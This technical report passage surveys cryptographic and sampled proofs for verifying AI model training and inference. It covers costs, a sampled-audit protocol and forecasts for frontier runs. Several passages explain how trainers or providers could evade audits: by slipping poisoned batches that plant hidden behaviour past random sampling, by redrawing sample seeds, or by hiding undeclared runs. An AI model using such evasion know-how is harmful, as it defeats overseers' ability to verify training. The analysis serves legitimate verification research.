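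VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on an A100 GPU. Xia and colleagues note that this is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When they ran the software on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, proving took 327 seconds. At 250 seconds per step, a fine-tuning job with 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove on one GPU, which would be affordable. Verification is less practical, because VeriLoRA doesn't merge the proofs of different steps, and checking each proof takes 14 to 31 percent as long as producing it.

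These times are a weaker guide to training a model from scratch, because LoRA avoids much of the work. The backward pass still sends errors through the original weights, but it doesn't compute gradients for them, so a step takes about 4 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The optimizer updates only the small set of added weights, and the prover commits to the original weights only once. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, that commitment takes 156 to 554 seconds. If the prover had to repeat it after every step, a step for the largest model would take about three times as long.

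| System | What the proof covers | Model | Data per step or proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Complete training steps | 10 million parameters | 64 images | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | Complete steps, with recursion | 10 million parameters | 16 images | 15–22 min |
| SUMMER | Complete steps, with recursion | 12 million parameters | — | 70 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion parameters | One batch of text | About 250 s |
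| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 s |

### Proving a score instead of the training

The last row is for a different kind of claim. *zkLLMPoT* avoids the cost of training proofs by proving how well the finished model performs:

v = L(f(W, S))

Here W is the committed weights, S is a set of test texts, f is the model, L is a measure such as the average prediction error, and v is the score. The auditor first chooses the measure and the range of acceptable scores, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adjust the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on these texts and proves the score.

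The separately measured operations add up to 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens, however many steps the training took. The auditor can check the result in under half a second without seeing the weights or the training data.

An auditor can test for unequal performance by comparing the model's error on texts about two groups of people, or measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests. A very low error on one text suggests that the model memorized it, which is indirect evidence about the training data.

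A test score doesn't show how the model was trained, though. A model could pass even if it was trained on stolen books or with more compute than the law allows. A trainer can also prepare for the general kind of test even when the test texts are hidden. After an audit, the trainer knows the texts and could train the next version on them, so every audit needs new texts.

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) also prove a property of the result instead of the steps. The prover shows that the trained model is close to the best possible one, and the size of this claim doesn't depend on the number of steps either. The method requires a convex training problem, meaning roughly that the error has only one valley. It doesn't extend to neural networks, whose training isn't convex.

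Tan and colleagues also point out a weakness in step-by-step proofs. A trainer who chooses the random seed could try many seeds, keep the one that biases the model in the desired direction, and give a valid proof of that run. A full proof of training should therefore use a seed that the trainer can't choose.

### A full proof for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 31 million H100-hours. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 GPUs. That total agrees with the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

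FlashProve's rate for inference, 0.56 picoseconds per parameter and token, gives the time to prove all the forward passes:

0.56 × 10⁻¹² s × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² s

That is nearly 1 billion GPU-hours. Training takes three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, so the full proof would take about 2.9 billion GPU-hours, 95 times as many as the run itself used. At $2.50 per hour, the proof would cost about $7.4 billion, compared with $78 million for the run. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would need about 20 years to finish it. Proving the run as fast as it was trained would take about 1.6 million H100s.

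If every step used 16 million tokens, the run would have about 975,000 steps. By the same calculation, each step would take 32 GPU-hours to run. Proving it would take about 3,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $7,600.

Recommitting to the weights adds little proving time. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the 400.7 billion parameters of Llama 4 Maverick. At that rate, committing to Llama 3.1's weights and both optimizer averages would take about 2 hours per step. The weights in FlashProve have only 4 bits each, and more precise ones could take longer. But even at the much slower rate in *zkLLMPoT*, about 130 nanoseconds per number, the commitments would take 44 hours, or 1.5 percent of the time needed to prove the step. Proving the optimizer's arithmetic also adds little. At Solberg's rate of 0.15 nanoseconds per lookup, 100 lookups for each weight would take less than 2 GPU-hours.

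This work is small because it is done once per step, while the rest of the proving work grows with the number of tokens. In a batch of only 10,000 tokens, recommitting to the three lists at FlashProve's speed would take about as long as everything else. The commitment therefore takes up a much larger share of the proving time for VeriLoRA's small batches than it would for a frontier run.

The prover would have to join many proofs. FlashProve handles 24,576 tokens at a time, so each training step would need about 650 batches and the whole run about 635 million. Without recursion, the proofs would total about 290 petabytes, at FlashProve's 18.78 MB per 1,024 tokens. Kaizen shows that recursion can reduce a training history to one small proof, but only for a network 40,000 times smaller. Solberg's estimates for hashing suggest that recursion could add only a few percent to the proving time.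 Each proof would also need a smaller soundness error, because the errors can add up across batches. If each batch had Sable's error of 2⁻¹⁰³, the total over 635 million batches could reach about 2⁻⁷⁴.

Although each training step builds on the one before, different machines can prove different steps at the same time once the training has run, provided they have the weights for each one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the model's weights takes about 810 GB, so saving every step would require nearly 800 petabytes. The trainer could instead save the weights and optimizer averages every 1,000 steps, which would take about 4 petabytes, and rerun the steps in between. Rerunning the entire training once would add about 1 percent to the cost of the proof.

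### How uncertain is the estimate?

No one has measured a backward pass being proved at FlashProve's rate. Tripling the forward pass's proving time gives only a rough estimate for a training step, because proving time depends mainly on the number of committed values and lookups. The backward pass might need only about as many of these as the forward pass, which would make the multiplier closer to 2. It mainly adds one error for each intermediate value, and the weight gradients add little because the prover can commit to their total over the batch once per step. However, splitting high-precision errors into smaller pieces could raise the multiplier above 3.

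The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses the 327 seconds that Xia and colleagues measured for VeriLoRA and assumes that the step covered one text. This is the only rate based on a measured backward pass through a model with billions of parameters, but it was measured on an A100 and leaves out the gradients of the original weights.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Multiple of the run | Cost at $2.50 per hour |
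|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve's rate, doubled | 2.0 billion | 63 | $4.9 billion |
| FlashProve's rate, tripled | 2.9 billion | 95 | $7.4 billion |
| Sable's rate for 16,384-token texts, tripled | 3.9 billion | 127 | $9.9 billion |
| VeriLoRA's rate of 12.3 ps, as measured | 22 billion | 700 | $54 billion |

Llama 3.1 405B's wider layers could lower the cost. They are 16,384 numbers wide, about three times as wide as Qwen2.5-32B's, so each committed number covers more arithmetic. But the model was trained on texts longer than the 1,024 tokens FlashProve can handle, and attention over longer texts would raise the cost.

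A larger uncertainty is that frontier runs use floating-point arithmetic, so a proof of an integer run would be about a different run. An integer model can be a useful substitute for the original in inference, but in training, small rounding differences change the weights after the first step, and every later step starts from the changed weights. The integer run would end with a different model, so the trainer would have to use integer arithmetic from the start. It is unknown whether a frontier model trained this way would be as good, and the trainer would also lose the speed of software built for floating-point training.

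Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a substitute for floating-point arithmetic unacceptable for checking training, because the verifier wants to know which operations the GPUs performed. Proving floating-point arithmetic exactly could take far more computation. A matrix product in integers is a plain sum of products, so the prover can skip the individual terms. If the hardware rounds the running total along the way, the result is no longer a plain sum, and the prover has to account for the rounding. The Llama run involved about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiplications. One lookup for each, at 0.15 nanoseconds, would take about 800 billion GPU-hours, or 25,000 times as many as the run itself used. GPUs don't round after every multiplication, so a well-designed proof might need fewer lookups, but each rounding step would also require other work.

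### Why an earlier estimate was 5,000 times higher

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000×, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that overhead, proving the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 16 trillion GPU-hours and cost about $39 trillion. The estimate is about 5,000 times the overhead of 95× calculated from FlashProve's rate.

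Faster provers explain only part of the difference. Tripling zkLLM's 2024 rate of about 30 picoseconds and comparing it with the speed of the Llama run gives an overhead of about 5,000. FlashProve's rate is 54 times lower, which reduces the overhead to 95. When Baker and colleagues published their estimate, it was therefore already about 100 times higher than zkLLM's rate would have suggested.

The remaining factor of 100 probably comes from starting with a different inference rate. An overhead of 5 × 10⁵ corresponds to a rate of about 2,900 picoseconds, which is typical of provers tested on small models and ordinary processors. Provers for small training runs also lead to very high estimates, but as with inference, rates from small models are a poor guide to large ones. For example, if zkDL takes one second for 64 images and 10 million parameters, and one image counts as one token, its rate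 would give an overhead of about 90,000 for Llama.

The overhead could still plausibly reach the hundreds of thousands if a proof had to reproduce every floating-point rounding step in the original run. One lookup per multiplication would already give an overhead of 25,000, before any commitments. The estimate of 95 applies only if the trainer uses integer arithmetic and the backward pass turns out to be about as easy to prove as the forward pass.

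## How much can be saved by proving only random samples?

Proving 300 random steps of a frontier training run would cost about 3 percent as much as the run, whereas proving every step would cost roughly 100 times as much as the run. The sample would probably expose tampering if 1 percent of the steps were altered, but would almost certainly miss it if only ten steps were. For inference, sampled proofs have not yet been faster than full ones, although a simpler check that reveals parts of the model takes only milliseconds.

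### Commit first, sample afterwards

A spot check has three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and commits to its trace, divided into parts such as layers or training steps.
2. The verifier draws k parts at random.
3. The prover proves that each of these parts is correct, with the committed values as its inputs and outputs.

Suppose a share σ of the parts is wrong. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − σ, and k draws all miss them with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, so

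chance of catching the cheat = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If a fraction σ of a computation's parts are wrong, sampling about 3/σ parts at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them, however many parts the computation has. For example, if a tenth of the parts are wrong, about 30 samples are enough whether there are a thousand parts or a billion.

The prover must commit before the sample is drawn, because a prover who knew the sample in advance could compute only those parts correctly. Being able to redraw the sample is nearly as useful. If the sample is derived by hashing the prover's own commitments, the prover can change an irrelevant detail and get a new sample. A cheat that escapes 5 percent of the time then needs about 20 attempts on average. Lim and Yong tested this attack on their own sampled proofs, and according to Song it took 12.5 milliseconds. Two remedies are to take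 the randomness from an outside source after the prover has committed and to draw more samples. With Q attempts, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most Q(1 − σ)ᵏ.

One wrong part can be enough to make the result wrong, so σ can be very small. Lim and Yong proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds, three of them chosen at random. If the provider had run a different model, nearly every block would be wrong, and checking one random block would probably reveal the switch. If only one block were wrong, three random blocks would include it about 2 percent of the time, so Lim and Yong don't claim that their sample authenticates the whole inference.

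### 300 steps out of a million

The idea of checking frontier training by sampling goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold, and the trainer keeps records of the training run that produced them. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check the records. The scheme also tracks the chip supply so that nobody can train on a large number of chips that inspectors don't know about.

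Rerunning the training requires access to the weights and the data, which a cryptographic proof could keep secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for long sequences of training steps. Proving only a random sample of the steps makes the computation more manageable. The Llama 3.1 405B run took about 31 million GPU-hours and, by the earlier estimate, had about a million steps that would each take 3,000 GPU-hours to prove. Proving 300 of them would take 900,000 GPU-hours, equal to 2.9 percent of the GPU-hours used for the run.

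| Steps with tampering | Chance that 300 samples catch it | Samples for a 95% chance | Proving cost relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | Over 99.99% | 29 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | 299 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.3% | About 259,000 | 25 times |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 | 92 times |

The last two rows assume that the auditor never draws the same step twice. Catching tampering that affects ten steps would require proving a quarter of the run, so sampling would lose most of its advantage.

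Random sampling is therefore very unlikely to catch a few poisoned batches. If a trainer slipped undeclared text into ten batches to give the model a hidden behavior, 300 samples would almost certainly miss it. If the text were already in the committed dataset, even proving every step would not reveal it, because the training would have followed the declared procedure. Someone would have to find the text by examining the data.

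Sampling can't reveal an undeclared second run, because the committed trace covers only the declared one. Finding an undeclared run requires outside evidence, such as the chip tracking Shavit proposes.

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for verifying frontier training that combines sampled proofs with outside evidence. They think it could reach a working proof of concept in about 36 months. The design would check the floating-point operations that the GPUs actually performed, so the trainer wouldn't have to switch to integer arithmetic.

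Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of one training step. The description specifies the model's structure, the numerical precision, the order of additions, the order of the data and the random seed. The trainer then proves one step on a batch that the auditor picks from the committed dataset, which ties the description to a real computation.

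At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. Each step's hashes join a chain, so the trainer can't change them later. A device controlled by the auditor also hashes the data passing between servers. Without this independent record, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.

The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The trainer reruns those steps on its GPUs and passes the values to a zkVM, which checks that they match the earlier hashes and that the sampled operations are correct. The auditor does not see the weights or the data.

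To answer these challenges, the trainer needs the weights from each sampled step. In this design, the trainer keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 TB for a model with 405 billion parameters, so the auditor must sample each group of steps before the trainer deletes its weights.

### Why floating-point proofs need samples within each step

Thaler's method for matrix products requires sums to come out the same in any order, which floating-point sums don't always do. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each addition rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A random mixture of the correct outputs would therefore not match the same mixture of the inputs, and the check would reject correct results.

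The zkVM instead recomputes individual entries of each product, doing the operations in the same order as the GPU. One multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints. The auditor samples 4,605 entries per product. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. A single wrong entry is much harder to find, because the output for 2,048 tokens in a layer 16,384 numbers wide has 33.6 million entries, and the sample would include the wrong one about once in 7,300 times.

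For 2,048 tokens, the sampled entries and the other checks take about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. Checking all the multiplications would take about 3 × 405 billion × 2,048 × 90 = 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, about 8,600 times as many. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a saving of about 82,000 times, but the saving is about 8,600 times when calculated with their own figure of 90 constraints per multiplication.

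Assuming each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, one such proof would take 1,024 GPUs about 7 hours and cost about $14,000. That is more than 7,000 GPU-hours to prove a sample of the work on 2,048 tokens. The earlier estimate for integer arithmetic was 3,000 GPU-hours to prove a whole step with 16 million tokens. Checking native floating-point arithmetic would therefore take far more GPU time per token, even with sampling, than proving integer arithmetic in full.

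The $14,000 estimate is also too low for a frontier-sized batch. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and the estimate includes only 2,048 of them. With 16 million tokens, checking the sampled gradient entries directly would take more than 200 times as many constraints in total and cost about $3 million per step. The trainer could instead commit to a separate gradient for each group of 2,048 tokens and prove a sample of the groups, but tampering in a few groups could then go undetected.

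### What the training proposal would cost

Most of the estimated 2 to 10 percent added to the cost of training comes from making the run exactly repeatable. Ordinary GPU software adds numbers in whatever order they become available, so a rerun wouldn't reproduce the committed hashes. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, fixing the order slowed training steps by 1.6 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent for texts of 8,192. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

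Frontier runs usually split individual matrix products across GPUs, but these tests didn't. The repeatable methods of combining the pieces within a server cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to avoid this slowdown, but they have not built it.

The proofs come on top. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the following mix for a $100 million run with 100,000 steps:

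| Part proved | Cost per proof | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| Whole step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33 percent of the budget, but the protection depends on the kind of tampering. If 1 percent of steps were tampered with, the ten whole-step proofs would catch it only about 10 percent of the time. The 10,000 single-operation proofs would almost certainly catch it if every operation in the affected steps were wrong. If only one of the roughly 2,600 weight-matrix products in each affected step were wrong, they would catch it about 4 percent of the time.

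The security analysis in the same paper assumes 1,000 sampled steps. If 1 percent of all steps were tampered with, a sample of that size would miss every one of them with a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. At $14,000 each, the 1,000 proofs would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the budget. The low proving cost therefore comes from a different sampling plan than the strong guarantee.

Limits on total training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, need much less proving because breaking them produces large discrepancies. If the trainer used a larger model than declared, the committed weights would have the wrong shape, which opening one of them could reveal. Extra training steps would produce more network traffic than declared. If the trainer used α times as much data as declared, a random step's input would fail to match the committed dataset with probability 1 −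 1/α. To detect a violation with 99 percent probability, a verifier would need seven random checks if the trainer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10 percent extra. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### Open problems in the training proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has done it for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their goal is a model with at least a million parameters whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. If this turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

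Two other problems could hold up the whole project. It needs a repeatable backward pass for attention that adds less than 5 percent to attention's running time, even for long texts. The auditor also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model, because the communication software has no fixed public format for them. The network device doesn't yet exist in an open design that all sides could inspect, and it wouldn't capture traffic between GPUs inside one server.

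Hardware errors could make honest trainers fail an audit. Large clusters produce about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 310 to 3,100 errors over 31 million GPU-hours. If the training run had a million steps and each error fell in a different one, a random sample of 300 steps would have a 9 to 60 percent chance of including at least one error. Rerunning that step correctly wouldn't reproduce the committed hashes, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish such errors from tampering.

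Other problems include proving floating-point products faster, supporting different chips, and writing software that converts training code into the required description. The basic design covers only the initial training of dense models in one data center. It would need to be extended to cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers.

### Sampled proofs of a model's replies

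Song's FlashProve-Next applies sampling to individual replies from an ordinary floating-point server. It divides the work into three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choice of each token. A single pool would make it too easy to cheat on short replies. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the reply accounts for about 5 percent of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheaper model and still do about 95 percent of the computation correctly.

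The standard version draws 105 samples from each pool, or 315 in total. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts by a cheating provider and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of that allowance, 2⁻⁴¹, is for unlucky samples. If half of a pool is wrong, each sample misses the errors with probability 1/2, so k must satisfy

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

which gives k = 105. With a random seed from outside, Song allows for only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a total error of 2⁻²⁰. This requires 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

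The guarantee doesn't cover a provider who gets less than half of each pool wrong. Sampling is still likely to catch smaller errors if the provider can't redraw the sample. With an outside seed, 51 samples catch errors in a tenth of a pool 99.5 percent of the time. Without an outside seed, 105 samples would miss those errors about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider could feasibly redraw the sample that many times.

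Common ways of saving money usually affect much more than half of the work. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting another model or reducing the weights to 4 bits made 100 percent of the computation count as wrong under Song's accounting rule, which also counts an operation as wrong if the steps leading up to it contain errors. The result for skipping every other layer is less clear, because Song gives both 38 percent and about 99 percent for one version of this shortcut, and only the second figure is above half.

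The check allows for rounding error, so it also can't detect shortcuts whose effect is smaller than that error. In a test with texts of 32,768 tokens, an idealized method for identifying the least important attention values made it possible to skip 33 to 37 percent of the model's computation without failing the check.

Song measured both versions on complete replies from Qwen3-0.6B:

| Samples | GPU | Total proving time | Relative to inference of one request | Proof size | Time to verify |
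|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 1,009 times | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| 153, with an outside seed | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 103 times | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |

The smaller sample accounts for only part of the difference, because the second test also used a faster GPU and a newer prover. The second test's overhead of 103 is still higher than Sable's 50 for a complete proof of a much larger model, although the two baselines differ and Sable doesn't hide the weights. Each sample in FlashProve-Next requires a lot of extra work because the prover has to open hidden weights and earlier tokens without revealing which ones it used.

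Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the prover rather than from sampling. The 153-sample proof has 1.47 billion committed numbers and took 450 seconds of GPU proving time. That is about 300 nanoseconds per number, compared with about 1.1 nanoseconds for Sable. Song estimates that the standard version would need 3.3 to 3.5 billion numbers for 4,096 tokens and 5.2 to 6.6 billion for 32,768, so eight times as much text would at most double the work. If measurements with a faster prover confirmed this, sampling would save the most on long texts, where full proofs require the most computation.

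The provider also has to record values for every reply that a client might later ask it to prove. In tests with Qwen3-4B, recording reduced the server's speed by 1 to 13 percent. If proving a reply takes 103 times as much computation as generating it, proving 1 percent of replies would roughly double the provider's total computation.

### Random paths through the model

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cryptographic work by letting the client check a few numbers directly. Their protocol reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, although its proofs are somewhat larger.

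The provider commits to the weights in advance and to the trace after each reply. The client picks one number in the model's output at random. The provider opens that number, all the numbers that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the client recalculates the first number from the rest. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and −1, the result before the activation function must be 5. The client then picks one of the inputs at random, checks it the same way, and continues back through the layers to the prompt.

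Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking numbers at random places in the trace. But in their experiments, errors usually appeared only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass. A path always starts at the output and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

The main guarantee applies to a provider who runs a different model and reports its trace honestly. The chance of missing the substitution is at most the probability that two models with very different outputs have similar traces, plus the probability that the test misses a large difference between traces. Both probabilities have to be estimated from experiments. In tests with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the path check never missed a model that behaved very differently. Three kinds of forged traces also failed the check.

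The protocol has no such guarantee against a provider who makes up an arbitrary trace for a language model, and Anchuri and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A path also covers very little of the model. If one number in a layer of 4,096 were wrong, a path through a number chosen uniformly at random from that layer would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge, because the client sees the weights and intermediate values along the path.

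Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating when a provider answers many requests and faces a large penalty. That holds for a provider who cheats routinely, but not for one who changes a single important reply.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that needs no sampling if the client can use two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the providers disagree, they compare their committed traces at the midpoint, then keep halving the section where the disagreement begins. With a billion steps, it takes about 30 rounds to find a single disputed step, which the client can check.

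## When could a frontier training run be proved?

Developers could probably prove one training step of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters by 2028, and a random sample of steps from a frontier run around 2030. Proving every step for no more than the cost of the run itself is unlikely before the early 2030s. These dates are uncertain because nearly all the measured progress on large models came in a few months of 2026.

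### Published forecasts

Most published judgments of feasibility describe the provers available at the time and don't estimate when a frontier training run could be proved. When Shavit ruled out proofs for long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models in 2023, zkDL had only reached 10 million parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Nine months later, FlashProve's overhead was below 100x.

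In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* called it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. Its evidence is proving times for small image networks, which exaggerate the cost for large models. But the estimate of $7.4 billion for the Llama 3.1 405B run leads to the same conclusion.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raised two objections to cryptographic proofs in 2025. The first was a 500,000-fold overhead, an estimate that now looks far too high for a run in integer arithmetic. The second was secrecy. In most provers for neural networks, the verifier has to know the equations that the trace must satisfy, and these reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by using one public checking program for all models, which reads the architecture as a private input. The auditor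 sees only the architecture's hash, but could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

Their June 2026 paper also contains the clearest dated forecast. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept for sampled proofs would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Special chips for verifying training would take six to ten years, until 2032 to 2036, because manufacturers would have to design, verify, produce and certify them and then install them across whole clusters.

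The 36-month timeline is closer to a project plan than to a prediction. It assumes coordinated progress on the project's open problems and leaves out mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, which many frontier developers use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put their overhead about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate of 500,000, but their figure is for proving only a sample of a run, whereas the earlier estimate was for proving all of it.

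Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* reports Vitalik Buterin's estimate that the GKR protocol could reduce proof overhead from about 100 to less than 15. Shahabi works at Inference Labs, which develops a GKR prover. Sable already uses GKR for lookups and sumchecks for matrix products, and its overhead is still 50 to 200, so today's figures probably include much of this saving.

### Extending the trend

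The proving rate for large models fell from 30.2 picoseconds with zkLLM in April 2024 to 0.56 with FlashProve in November 2026, a factor of 54 in 31 months, or a halving every 5.4 months. Faster GPUs account for some of this. If they contributed a factor of 3.5, better provers contributed a factor of about 15, which on their own would have halved the rate every 7.9 months.

The slower pace is the better guide to future overhead, because new GPUs speed up training as well as proving. The estimate for the Llama run gives an overhead of 95 today. Reducing it to 1 takes log₂ 95 ≈ 6.6 halvings:

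6.6 × 7.9 months ≈ 52 months

This puts the date in early 2031. Reaching an overhead of 5 percent would take 10.9 halvings, which would last until 2034. The table shows how much these dates depend on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Overhead today | Halving time | Overhead of 1 | Overhead of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's pace in 2025 (16-fold in a year) | 95 | 3 months | 2028 | 2029 |
| Trend since zkLLM, including faster GPUs | 95 | 5.4 months | 2029 | 2031 |
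| Same trend without faster GPUs | 95 | 7.9 months | 2031 | 2034 |
| Half that pace | 95 | 16 months | 2035 | 2041 |
| VeriLoRA's measured rate as the starting point | 700 | 7.9 months | 2033 | 2035 |
| Floating point, one lookup per multiplication | 25,000 | 7.9 months | 2036 | 2039 |

Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, especially when the two systems proved different kinds of computation. zkLLM proved a dense model and accepted small deviations, while FlashProve proved a mixture-of-experts model with 4-bit weights and exactly defined rounding. Neither measurement includes a backward pass.

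Progress between the two dates was also very uneven. If the rate had halved every 5.4 months, it would have reached about 1.2 picoseconds by May 2026, but none of the provers compared earlier had gone below zkLLM's 30 picoseconds by then. A forecast made that spring with the same method would have shown no progress in two years.

Then three systems reached similar rates within about three months. Attestable's speeds, which noze reported in August 2026, correspond to 0.42 to 0.61 picoseconds, close to the rates of Sable and FlashProve. This could mean that fast provers became possible once developers combined small fields, hash-based commitments and well-written GPU code. In that case, much of the 54-fold gain came from a one-time change, and the next large gain will need a new idea. But all three systems are early versions, and Attestable's developers expect substantial further optimization,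 so the rate may keep falling for a while without new mathematics.

### What could slow the decline

**Commitments.** In Sable's design, committing to the trace, which means encoding and hashing each number in it once, takes about a thirtieth of the proving time. Even if everything else took no time, a proof of the Llama run would still need about four times as many GPU-hours as the run itself. Llama's wider layers might reduce this to between one and two times. On the slower trend, the overhead would reach four around the end of 2029. Further progress would then depend on committing to fewer numbers or committing much faster, so the dates for an overhead of 5 percent are much less certain than those for an overhead of 1.

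Proving a text of 131,072 tokens takes about seven times as long per token as proving one of 4,096, according to the earlier extrapolation for Qwen2.5-32B. The model's arithmetic per token slightly more than doubles, so the overhead roughly triples. Training entirely on texts of this length would delay the dates by about a year.

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the size of their 2026 training runs. The best-documented large run is still Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would be 26 times larger. The training would cost about $2 billion at the same efficiency, and proving all of it would cost about $195 billion at late-2026 rates.

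A larger run takes more GPUs to prove, though its size doesn't by itself raise the overhead. If the proving rate halves every 7.9 months, provers become about 2.9 times as efficient each year. If training runs grow faster than that, a full proof of the newest run will take more GPU-hours every year, even as the overhead falls.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Because this training data is created during the run, a proof has to show that the committed model wrote the answers with the committed random seeds and that the scores are correct. Many methods also compare the model with a frozen earlier copy, and the proof has to cover that comparison too.

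Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with math and coding problems that a fixed program can score. If a trained model did the scoring, that model would need its own proof of training. Running a large set of software tests inside a zkVM could still take a lot of computation.

Reinforcement learning could nevertheless have a lower overhead than training on existing text, because writing the tokens makes up most of the trainer's costs and adds little to the cost of the proof. At the prices calculated earlier from Solberg's measurements, writing a million tokens costs $1.28. Training on them costs about $0.23, if a training step takes three times as much work as reading. Proving the training step at three times Sable's rate would cost $47. That is 31 times the combined cost of writing and training, but about 200 times the cost of training alone.

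This calculation assumes that the trainer uses every answer and that the answers come from the same weights as the training forward pass, so that one proof can cover both. Larger batches would make writing each answer less expensive, which would raise the overhead again. Discarded answers would also need proofs if the training procedure depends on how the trainer chose which answers to keep.

### What could speed it up

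**Low-precision training.** H100 and B200 GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32-bit integers. These sums are exact regardless of the order of addition, so Thaler's method could prove the matrix products the GPU actually computed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no frontier developer trains a model entirely this way. Frontier developers are moving toward 8-bit and 4-bit floating point instead, which still involves rounding.

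Using integers only for the matrix products might be enough. According to noze, Attestable's prover converts only these products to integers and handles the nonlinear operations in floating point. If Attestable's results hold up, a trainer could keep floating-point arithmetic for softmax and normalization, where rounding errors may matter more, and the prover would still avoid checking each multiplication separately.

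**Proofs that tolerate rounding.** Researchers have also designed a sumcheck for approximate calculations, which accepts a result if it is close enough to the correct one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working version for floating-point matrix products could reduce their main proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. It would need commitments that remain secure when values are only approximately right, and an error allowance large enough for honest rounding but too small to hide tampering.

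Anthropic's Claude helped build FlashProve, so AI probably contributed to the recent trend. Better models could shorten the engineering work and might find new proof methods. They could also make ordinary training software faster, which would raise the overhead of any prover that didn't improve as much.

Chips that only make proofs could arrive sooner than the six to ten years forecast for chips that monitor training. All sides would have to trust a monitoring chip, but a verifier can check a proof whatever hardware produced it. GenZA's simulations showed about a 40-fold gain over a GPU for small general-purpose proofs. If proofs for language models gained as much, and the chip cost the same per hour as a GPU, the gain would equal more than three years of progress at the slower trend.

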